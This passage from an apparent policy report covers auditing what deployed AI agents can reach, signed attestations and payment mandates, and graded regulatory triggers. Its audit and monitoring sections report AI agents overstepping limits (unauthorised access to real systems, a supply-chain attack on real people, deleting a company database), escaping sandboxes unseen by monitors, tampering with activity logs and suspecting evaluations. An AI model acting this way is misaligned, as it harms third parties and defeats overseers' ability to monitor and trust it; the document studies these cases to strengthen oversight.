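Version C's payment rule uses the supplier register and the invoice, neither of which shows whether the paper arrived. Salfeld-Nebgen's design, from June 2026, addresses this gap with attestations, signed statements from independent sources that know the relevant facts. For the paper, the source could be the warehouse's stock system. His software example concerns an agent that has finished a new feature and wants to release it to users:

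1. The agent declares that it intends to release the software. A central hub gives the request a random identification number and lists the evidence it requires.
2. The agent collects attestations from three separate systems. One runs automated tests, one records other programmers' reviews and one scans for security flaws. Each signs its statement with its own private key and includes the request's number and an expiry time.
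3. The agent submits the attestations. The hub checks the signatures, the numbers and the expiry times, and makes sure that none is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule. The tests must have passed and covered at least 80% of the code, at least two reviewers must have approved, no review comments may remain unresolved, and the scan must have found no critical or high-severity flaws.
5. If the release meets the rule, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission to do so. It then adds the decision and the evidence to a log.

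The agent cannot forge an attestation, because it doesn't have the other systems' keys. It also cannot reuse yesterday's test results, because they have a different number. In the example, the testing system reports that the tests passed and covered 94.2% of the code, which satisfies the testing part of the rule.

Each log entry includes a digital fingerprint of earlier ones, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain of fingerprints. Kodathala, whose gateway keeps a similar log, points out that someone with full control of the database could rewrite the entire chain. Keeping a copy of the latest fingerprint outside the company would expose the rewrite.

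With the log and the public keys, an auditor can establish which system signed each fact, for which release and when, without relying on the agent's account. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary policy log, in which the company itself may have supplied all the facts. But a signature doesn't prove that a fact is true. The hub will accept a false result if the testing system is faulty or somebody has stolen its key.

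Salfeld-Nebgen lists other limits. A fact can change between the check and the action, as when somebody discovers a security flaw a minute after the scan. A short expiry time reduces this risk but cannot eliminate it. The hub also cannot determine whether the declared action is what the user wanted, or whether 80% coverage is a sensible requirement.

Collecting evidence also takes time and engineering work, which Salfeld-Nebgen considers worthwhile for high-stakes actions but perhaps not for routine ones. If version C needed three attestations for each of 10,000 monthly invoices, other systems would have to sign 30,000 statements a month. He has published a prototype, but no measurements of how many bad actions it stops or how many good ones it delays.

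### Signed mandates for payments

When an agent buys something, the seller and the payment firms also need evidence that its user agreed. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he says it is unresolved who is really behind an agent's transaction and how anyone could confirm it.

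Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, tries to limit what an agent can do by using mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies two kinds. The seller checks a checkout mandate, which covers the goods, and the payment firms check a payment mandate, which covers the money.

Suppose version C also orders the company's paper. A manager wants 40 boxes for no more than £480 and will be away when the agent finds them. She reviews these conditions on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code with no language model, and signs them. The signed conditions are called open mandates. They include the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.

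Version C then finds a seller, which signs a record of the basket and its price. The agent uses its own key to sign closed mandates for that basket. The firm that holds the company's payment details checks the payment against the manager's conditions before releasing a payment credential. The seller checks the basket before completing the sale. Ordinary code must make these checks, even if the seller uses an AI agent. If the manager is available, she can approve the final basket herself.

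Mandates would help the shopper who wanted an agent to find a shirt but not buy it. A shop that required a signed mandate for purchases would refuse the agent's order because the shopper had not signed one, but the order would still go through at a shop that accepted the old token.

The protocol also has to prevent an agent from using the same open mandate for several purchases. The specification prohibits an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. But the shopping agent is responsible for following this rule, and the specification also treats that agent as a potential attacker, so it would be safer if a payment firm also counted how many times the mandate was used.

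Mandates do not determine who should pay when the agent stays within its limits but buys the wrong thing. Suppose the manager's conditions did not specify a paper size, and version C bought A3 for printers that take only A4. Every signature is valid, the price is under £480 and the seller delivered exactly what version C ordered, so the seller has strong evidence that it did nothing wrong. But the company has 40 boxes of paper it cannot use, and the mandates do not establish whether the manager should have been clearer or the agent's provider should have built a more careful agent.

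The specification leaves the details of resolving disputes to others. AP2's overview presents the mandates as evidence that could help payment networks decide who is accountable for a mistaken purchase. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) argues that no rule currently determines who bears the loss when, for example, an agent arranging a $5,000 family holiday books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend.

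Wagman wants mandates to record a price limit and the user's priorities, including conditions such as asking before any non-refundable purchase. This would prevent some mistakes, but the manager who forgot to mention A4 would probably have left it out of a longer form too. Her proposal to settle liability in advance is more promising. One option is to assign the loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made the party that had not adopted chip technology pay for certain kinds of counterfeit fraud.

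For now, some companies avoid the question by keeping a person involved. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase. Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear, because an agent that needs approval each time does little more than speed up checkout.

Work on shared records is under way. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a way for firms involved in a payment to see what a consumer authorised an agent to do. US Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July 2026 that would generally require certain agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the national standards agency to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority to an agent. According to Fortune, the bill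 would not expressly require evidence that links the records of different companies. The shopper with the unwanted shirt could therefore have a complete log from the agent's provider and still be unable to connect it to the shop's order.

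## How can an auditor find out what a deployed system can do?

An agent's tool list shows the actions it has been granted. Its reachable actions also include anything those actions can set off in other systems. For example, PocketOS's coding agent used a key it found to delete the company's data. An auditor therefore has to work out the reachable actions separately.

Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it can happen) and effects (facts it makes true). The reachable set is the smallest set that contains the granted actions and every further action whose missing preconditions the actions in the set can bring about. The definition specifies the smallest set because otherwise a list of everything that could ever happen in the company would also qualify, including actions that no chain of steps leads to.

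An auditor can build the set in rounds:

1. Start with the granted actions.
2. Add every action, by any connected system, whose missing preconditions the actions on the list can bring about.
3. Repeat the second step with the longer list until a round adds nothing.

### A payment without a payment tool

Suppose the company with the accounts assistant also has a records assistant, which may edit supplier records and submit invoices. It has no payment tool and no access to the bank. But the company's accounting software automatically pays any invoice under £1,000 that matches a supplier record, using the account number in that record.

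| Round | Actions added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Edit a supplier record, submit an invoice | The company granted them |
| 1 | Pay less than £1,000 to any bank account | The assistant can write a record with any account number, and an invoice that matches it |
| 2 | Obtain goods from a supplier that dispatches them on payment | The assistant can bring about the payment |
| 3 | None | The search ends |

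The records assistant can therefore pay people. The rule doesn't limit the number of invoices, so fifty of them at £999 each would cost the company £49,950. A fraudster would only need to send a forged email that led the assistant to replace a supplier's account number and enter an invoice.

The auditor can also work backwards from a feared outcome. If that outcome is money leaving the company's account, for example, the auditor asks which software can send money, what that software requires, and who can supply each requirement. Working backwards is quicker when only a few outcomes matter, but working forwards can reveal dangers nobody had thought of.

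Taking away one of the assistant's two permissions seems the natural remedy, but neither removal is enough.

| Change | What the assistant can still bring about |
|---|---|
| Remove the permission to edit supplier records | A payment to a genuine supplier for an invoice that the assistant invented |
| Remove the permission to submit invoices | A payment to the wrong account when a genuine supplier's next invoice arrives |
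| Lower the automatic limit to £500 | The same payments in smaller amounts |
| Hold any payment that relies on a record or invoice the assistant wrote, until a clerk releases it | No payment without the clerk |

Holding these payments for a clerk works because it adds a precondition that the assistant cannot bring about. The company changes one rule in its accounting software, and the assistant keeps both permissions. The software must record who wrote each entry, in a field that the assistant cannot edit. If the clerk releases payments without reading them, the auditor should put the payment back on the list.

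### What an auditor can prove

The search in rounds always finishes if the auditor can list every possible action in advance. Each round either adds at least one action or ends the search, so 500 possible actions take at most 500 rounds. The method is quick because it never removes a fact once an action has made it true. This can overstate what an agent can do, for example if changing a supplier's record cancels its open invoices, but listing an action the agent can't take does less harm in an audit than missing one it can.

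Access-control systems in general are much harder to check, as Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). They represented a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. Each cell contains the rights that the user or program has over that thing, such as "read" or "own". Commands can change the table, for example by letting a file's owner give somebody else the right to read it, or by creating a program, which adds a row and a column. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that did not contain it before.

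Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no general method can decide, for every such system, whether a given right can leak. Their proof builds a table that imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer. The cells hold the machine's memory, the commands carry out its instructions, and creating new rows and columns adds memory as needed. The right leaks only if the machine halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can decide whether such a machine halts, so none can decide whether the right leaks.

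Restricted systems are easier to check. If commands cannot create anything new, the number of possible tables is finite, and a computer could in principle examine them all. In practice there may be far too many, since just ten programs, ten files and two rights give 2<sup>200</sup> tables, a 61-digit number. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also showed that an algorithm can always answer the question if each command makes only one change to the table. The take-grant model is a narrower scheme in which programs pass on rights by a few fixed rules. Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder published a method for it in 1977 whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the system.

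Version D of the accounts assistant, which can run any code, does not fit the restricted cases. It can write new programs, create files and schedule jobs for later, so nobody can list all its actions in advance. An auditor can't rely on reading its programs either, because no general method can determine everything a program will do from its text.

An auditor can still reach a useful conclusion about version D by examining the computer it runs on instead of the code. The auditor assumes that version D can do anything that the computer's network connections, files and credentials permit. If the computer can connect only to the accounting software, with a credential that permits only reading, version D cannot change a record, whatever program it writes, provided that the isolation holds. If the computer has an open internet connection and the finance director's bank login, the auditor should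 report that the reachable set has no known limit, because a list of only the actions the auditor found would be misleading.

### Listing tools and tracing connections

In a full audit, the auditor lists the agent's tools and credentials, traces which systems these give access to, tests these findings in a copy of the environment, compares them with the logs, and repeats the work whenever something changes.

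An audit should begin with an inventory of the agent's external actions, which Nannini and colleagues treat as the provider's basic compliance task. The company's own list may be incomplete because staff install agents without telling anyone. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, recommends looking for configuration files, which are evidence of an installed agent even when it is not running. These files can list the agent's MCP servers, small programs that supply tools through the Model Context Protocol.

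The auditor should record the credential each tool uses as well as the tool's name. A server on the user's own computer runs with that user's permissions, according to the protocol's documentation. A server whose only tool reads a calendar may therefore be able to delete the user's files, and a fault or an attacker could cause it to do so. Attackers can also alter the configuration files. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists this as a known technique.

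An inventory can miss a forgotten key in an old file, like the one at PocketOS. It also reveals little about what an agent can do with general-purpose tools. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that the risks of a tool for transferring cryptocurrency are clear, while a browser can download both necessary files and malware. A browser takes up one line in an inventory, but an agent using it may be able to act on every website where the user is logged in.

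Tracing begins with everything the agent can change. For each item, the auditor asks which software reads it and what that software then does. The auditor would find the automatic payment rule at this stage, in the accounting software's settings. Other agents need tracing too, because one agent's edit to a customer record could trigger another.

The trace usually stops at the company's boundary, because the auditor cannot inspect the software of the company's bank or suppliers. In the supplier example, the auditor might have to ask the supplier to learn that a payment brings goods. Tracing the software also misses people who carry out whatever appears in a queue, like a caretaker who faces discipline for leaving jobs undone, so the auditor has to interview them.

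### Testing in a copy and reading the logs

The auditor next checks these findings in a copy of the company's systems, with invented suppliers and a dummy bank. For example, a short script could use the records assistant's credentials to change a supplier's account number and submit an invoice for £1. If the dummy bank receives a payment order, those credentials are enough to trigger a payment. The test does not involve the model, so the result is the same whichever model the company uses.

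A different kind of test examines how the model behaves, for instance when it receives a forged invoice. Paduraru and colleagues describe a systematic way to run such tests. Software records every message, tool call and change to the agent's memory. The testers write rules that a program can check, such as requiring verification before any action with outside effects. A second program searches, within a fixed budget, for small changes to the inputs that make the agent break a rule. It can also simulate faults, such as a service that times out or returns old data. When a run breaks a rule, the software identifies the first step that broke it and can replay the run. Paduraru and colleagues have not yet reported results, so it is unclear how many real faults this search would find.

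A copy of the real environment can differ from it in ways that nobody notices. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. An auditor should therefore check from inside the copy that it cannot reach real systems before asking an agent to attempt anything dangerous.

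The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar problem even though it had provided internet access deliberately. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents in a small number of test runs took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest security tests. Before resuming, it tightened its internet access controls, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design.

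The auditor can check the whole map against logs from the live system. If the agent has taken an action that is not on the list, the map is incomplete. If it has never taken an action on the list, the company may be able to remove a permission the agent does not need. But logs cannot show a route that nobody has used. If the records assistant could cause a false payment but had not done so in years of work, its log would look the same as that of an assistant that could not cause one.

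People also have to search the right logs. Anthropic first looked for incidents in about 141,000 transcripts where it believed Claude could have had internet access. It used an AI agent to search them because there were so many and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. This search missed a set of transcripts where Claude also had access, one of which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

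Other companies' logs may not show that an agent was involved. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues studied, only seven had published stable identifiers that websites could use to recognise the agent. Six presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser.

An audit describes a system on one day, so auditors should repeat it when the system gets a new tool, model or permission. They should also repeat it when a connected system changes, which is easier to overlook. If the finance department raised the limit for automatic payments from £1,000 to £5,000, the records assistant could trigger payments five times as large, although nobody had changed the assistant. Repeating the audit does not help with changes that nobody reports, such as an update to a supplier's software.

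### Models that suspect a test

A behavioural test is informative only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it would in deployment. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how this condition and others that oversight depends on are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

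A model can suspect a test without acting any differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema, a writer on the forum LessWrong, examined Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, which used tools for inspecting the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, an automated judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema argues that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an auditor doesn't know how much to discount a good result.

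Bad results deserve more weight, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which the model, during an AISI test, attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with something its targets rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

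An auditor can use behavioural tests to show that an agent is dangerous, but not that it is safe. The auditor should judge what the agent can do from its credentials, its connections and scripted tests like the £1 invoice, because the model cannot change these even if it detects that it is being tested.

Monitoring the live system avoids the artificial setting of a test, but it has also become less reliable. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitoring program read the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

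AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps, so the result doesn't estimate how often a customer's agent would escape. Still, it is a good reason not to treat an action log that shows nothing suspicious as proof of safety. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

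A company also needs to keep its logs where the agent cannot edit them. 凤凰网科技 reports that, according to OpenAI, agents running its GPT-6 Astra model had tried to tamper with records of their activity. Their reasoning about these attempts remained visible, and the outside evaluator METR found no evidence that they had altered that reasoning.

### What surveys of deployed agents show

Three studies published in 2026 give a broader view of the agents and tools in use. They collected very different kinds of evidence.

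| Study | Sample | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 products, with 45 items of information sought on each | Read public documents, tried demos where possible and wrote to developers, but ran no experiments on the agents |
| Anthropic | 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls through its public API | Had Claude estimate the risk, autonomy and safeguards of each call from its context |
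| Stein | 177,436 public tools on 19,388 MCP servers, with download figures for 3,854 servers | Had a model classify each tool, and compared samples with the judgments of 14 people |

The AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues mostly shows how little outsiders can learn about deployed agents. The researchers looked for 1,350 items of information across 30 products and found nothing for 227 of them. The gaps were largest on safety, where 135 of 240 items were blank. Only nine products had documentation of a sandbox or similar isolation, and four had a published safety report on the agent itself, not just the model inside it. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four products.

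Anthropic had evidence of what agents actually did, and about 80% of the tool calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Anthropic considers its estimates of human involvement an upper bound, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. People were involved in an estimated 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks also tend to involve more steps, so permitted actions have more chances to combine.

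Anthropic could not reliably link separate calls into a single piece of work, so the records assistant's false payment would appear in its data as two unrelated events, an edited record and a submitted invoice. Neither would look like a payment, and both would seem reversible.

Stein, a researcher at AISI and the University of Oxford, measured which tools developers make available to agents. He sorted them into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. An auditor learns least from an inventory when it lists tools of this kind. The number of public servers with payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

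These figures measure interest better than use. People can install a server without an agent ever calling its tools, yet Stein counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. Developers trying out new tools may account for many downloads. The study also misses private tools, which companies are likely to build for their own accounts and databases. Human checkers agreed with the model's sorting of tools in 81% of cases, so some labels are probably wrong, but mislabelling alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 27% to 65%.

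Stein's method would count both of the records assistant's tools as action tools but neither as a payment tool. His payment figures therefore probably leave out many agents that can cause a payment through other software. None of the three studies measured reachable actions, which depend on the systems around each agent.

Public tools may also become a poorer source of evidence. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. He warns that his method will stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as they need them.

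### Who can give an auditor access

To find out how the records assistant could cause a payment, an outside auditor would need the assistant's tool settings and credentials, the accounting software's rules, the logs, and a copy of the systems for testing. The company that deployed the assistant controls nearly all of this, though a software supplier might have to agree to the copy. The auditor would not need access to the model's internals.

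Responsibility is more divided when a company builds its agent on another firm's platform. Staufer and colleagues observe that the platform provider cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use the agent, while the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. An auditor hired by either one would see only part of the system. OpenAI is in a better position with ChatGPT Agent because it controls the model and the surrounding software and can see how people use the product, but it has limited control over the outside tools and websites the agent uses.

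Government testers have a different kind of access, which depends on the developer's cooperation. AISI could test Mythos 5.2 before its release because Anthropic provided it, but such cooperation is not guaranteed. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released the earlier Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, the first time it had done so. Testing a model also cannot reveal whether a company that uses the model has an automatic payment rule in its accounting software.

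An outside review can help even before the reviewer reads anything. While assembling records to share with METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed.

Anyone can monitor public tools without permission. Stein developed his method for doing this as part of a collaboration between AISI and the Bank of England. The method can alert a financial regulator to the spread of payment tools, but the regulator would then have to ask individual firms what their agents can reach, and would need a legal power to compel an answer. An auditor hired by the company gets access by contract, but independent researchers usually have neither a contract nor a legal power.

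## How would an action-based rule sort real systems, and where would it fail?

An action-based trigger is useful only if it covers dangerous systems that other triggers miss, without covering too many harmless ones. Four possible triggers are worth comparing:

- having a body
- any ability to act, even if a person must approve each action
- consequential action without real human choice, meaning that the system's actions could do serious harm and nobody is in a position to stop a bad one
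- computing power and revenue, which California and New York now use to pick out the developers of the most advanced models.

### How California and New York choose whom to regulate

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers companies that train very large general-purpose models. The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. That is ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

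Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same thresholds. The original version instead based its thresholds on computing spending, at $5 million for a single model and $100 million in total, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company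 large enough to face it.

Neither threshold depends on what a system can do, but both laws define catastrophic risk partly by a model's conduct. They list three kinds: giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, and committing a cyberattack or certain crimes with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The laws therefore already cover both advice and unsupervised action. However, the incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The loss of PocketOS's database did far less harm than that.

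### Eight systems under four triggers

The table below assumes that the chatbot, the accounts assistant and the coding agent all use a model from a large frontier developer. The coding agent can reach a live database, and a surgeon steers the surgical robot throughout the operation.

| System | Having a body | Any ability to act | Consequential action without real choice | Computing power and revenue |
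|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health chatbot | No | No | No | Yes |
| Credit score | No | No | Yes, if lenders almost always follow it | No |
| Accounts assistant, version B | No | Yes | Only if the clerk approves without checking | Yes |
| Accounts assistant, version C | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | Arguably | Yes | No | No |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | Yes | No | No |
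| Surgical robot | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A trigger based on having a body sorts these systems worst. It covers the vacuum cleaner but not the coding agent, and the only dangerous system it covers is the surgical robot, which medical-device law already regulates.

A trigger based on any ability to act covers the coding agent but treats it the same as a thermostat. A regulator that had to register every thermostat would have less time for coding agents. Casey and Lemley warn of a similar problem in California's law on social media bots, which defined "bot" so loosely that carrying a smartphone might make a person one.

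A trigger based on consequential action without real choice separates these systems much better. It leaves out the thermostat and the vacuum cleaner, and it covers the credit score if lenders simply follow the score. But it misses the health chatbot. It also misses the surgical robot because the surgeon makes the decisions, even though a software fault could kill the patient. And a regulator cannot apply this trigger from a product description, because whether version B and the credit score qualify depends on how people use them.

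Only the measures based on computing power and revenue cover the chatbot, and they do so through the model's developer, whose duties would be the same if the model had no tools. Neither measure requires anyone to check which databases the coding agent can delete. If a company ran version C on a small developer's model, neither state law would apply, although the assistant could make the same payments. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53, writing that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may be needed.

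These measures do have the large advantage of being easy to check. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the result. Revenue does well on all three criteria, but an action-based trigger does badly because identifying a system's reachable actions can require a full audit.

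Revenue thresholds are also easy to bargain over. The bill's supporters raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and made other changes to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

### Banning dangerous abilities

A bill in Congress would ban AI systems based on their capabilities. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), these include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*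 (2026) lists three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

Some of these traits involve action. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, also counts a system as superintelligent if it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". But the traits concern a system's abilities, not what anyone has connected it to. A model that could hack into computers would be illegal even in version A of the accounts assistant, which only gives advice. Version C would be legal with a weaker model, however much money it could send. The traits about weapons and deception require no tools, so the bill would cover some dangers that an action-based trigger misses.

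Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill's sponsors attribute two of the traits to today's models, so the bill would ban AI that people already use. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The dispute matters because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Applying a rule to a harmless system wastes a few hours if the rule only requires a company to keep a log, but the same mistake under this bill could close the company. A trigger therefore needs to be more precise when the duties are heavier, which is the main reason to grade the duties.

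### A graded rule

A graded rule could start with how much money or how many people a system's actions could affect before someone noticed a fault and stopped it. The figures below are illustrative.

| Tier | What the system could affect before somebody stops it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Up to £10,000, with no realistic danger of serious injury | None beyond ordinary law |
| 1 | Up to £250,000, or up to 100 people | A list of tools and credentials, logs that the system cannot edit, and a named person in charge |
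| 2 | Up to £5 million, or up to 10,000 people | The duties of tier 1, plus limits enforced outside the model, a stop control and yearly tests |
| 3 | Anything larger, or a realistic danger of death or serious injury | The duties of tier 2, plus registration and an independent audit before use |

Three further questions can then change the tier:

- Can the effect be undone? If not, the system moves up a tier.
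- Does a person really choose each action? If so, the system moves down a tier.
- Can the system give itself or others more access? If it can, and nobody has set a firm limit on that access, it goes straight to tier 3, because nobody knows how much it could affect.

Suppose version C pays invoices of up to £1,000 by itself, with a limit of £5,000 a day, and the company checks its accounts once a month. In a month of 20 working days, a fault could cost £100,000, so the assistant starts in tier 1. A fraudster is unlikely to return a payment, so the assistant moves up to tier 2. It stays there because nobody chooses the payments of up to £1,000 and it cannot change its own permissions.

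Version B with the same daily limit would fall to tier 1 if a clerk had two minutes for each payment and caught most planted errors. It would stay in tier 2 if the clerk approved a payment every nine seconds.

A new tool does not always change the assistant's tier. Version C would stay in the same tier if the company let it look up exchange rates. But a tool that runs code would turn it into version D, which might find a forgotten key and use it to reach other systems. The assistant would then move to tier 3 unless the company isolated the computer running the code from the bank and any stored credentials. A tool that creates logins for suppliers could also move the assistant to tier 3, because it could then give outsiders access.

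The company can also lower the tier itself by cutting the daily limit to £500. A month's loss could then not exceed £10,000, and version C would fall to tier 1. But version C could pay only one £480 invoice a day, so the company would have to decide whether the lighter duties were worth the delay.

Someone has to update these figures as prices and technology change. California's legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers SB 53 covers, so changes now require new legislation. New York gave its financial regulator broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's approach suits a graded rule better and fits Casey and Lemley's advice to let regulators write definitions, though it would leave companies less certain about their future duties.

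### Weak points and possible remedies

**Ordinary automation.** A thermostat in a flat would be exempt, but the same device protecting £2 million of vaccines in a warehouse would fall into tier 3 and need an independent audit, because spoiled vaccines cannot be restored. The simplest remedy is to limit the rule to AI, as the EU's AI Act does, and leave other automation to existing rules on medicines, machinery or trading. But a simple script with the same access as an AI agent would then escape the rule, as would software like Knight Capital's order router.

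**Approval for show.** A company could hire a clerk to click "approve" and claim the lower tier. The rule should therefore assume that no person is really deciding unless the company can show otherwise by planting enough errors to measure how often the clerk catches them. If a clerk catches 17 of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the uncertainty would shrink to about five percentage points either way. At two minutes each, those 200 checks would take less than seven hours. Inspection would take more work, but New York City's experience with hiring software suggests that companies left to classify themselves may not come forward.

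**Splitting.** The company could replace version C with ten assistants, each with a daily limit of £500. Each would be in tier 1, though together they could lose the same £100,000 a month as one assistant in tier 2. To prevent this, the rule could count together all systems that an organisation and its affiliates use for the same purpose. SB 53 similarly adds affiliates' revenue to a developer's own and counts later fine-tuning towards the computing threshold.

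Combining systems can also exaggerate the danger. A hospital with 300 small agents that order supplies might reach a high tier even if no single fault could affect them all. Combining damage is harder than combining systems. SB 53 sets a threshold of more than $1 billion in damage from "a single incident" but does not define an incident. If an agent stole $5,000 from each of 250,000 people over a year, the total would be $1.25 billion, but lawyers could argue over whether that was one incident or 250,000.

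**Tools added after sale.** A customer might connect a system to a bank the day after buying it. The customer should have to reassess the system before using the new tool, since the provider may not know about it. The provider could help by leaving powerful tools off by default and listing the risks each one adds. But a small business may lack the skill to judge whether a new tool moves its assistant from tier 2 to tier 3, and it may postpone a useful security update if every change means more paperwork.

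**Open-weight models.** Some developers publish a model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training, so that anyone can download, modify and run it. Such a model has no fixed tools when published, so an action-based rule would not apply until somebody deployed it. Another trigger could cover publication. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a summary of a 2025 Senate bill, releasing an advanced open-source system would count as deployment once its training passed 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The developer could then have to test the model with common tools before publishing it.

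This would slow publication, including for researchers with good reasons to want the weights. It also would not stop a criminal from running an older copy at home, removing its safeguards and giving it any tools they liked, because no regulator can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

### Who should carry the duty?

Four parties could have prevented many of the accidents described so far: the developer of the model, the provider of the agent, the company that deployed it and the owner of the system it acted on. Sometimes one organisation plays several of these roles. For example, a company that builds its own agent and lets it edit the company's database is the provider, deployer and owner.

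The case for making the model's developer responsible is that the developer can fix a fault once for every customer and usually has the most money and expertise. A bill described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) follows this reasoning. It would require leading AI companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. But shutting down a model would also stop every harmless service that used it, and would not affect downloaded copies. The developer also cannot see that one customer has given an agent the finance director's login. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer can still argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

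A provider that turns a model into an agent designs the agent's permission settings and approval screen. If the screen hides a supplier's new bank details, even a careful clerk has little chance of noticing a fraud. That is a good reason to make the provider responsible for safe default settings and accurate information. But the provider cannot know how every customer will use the agent.

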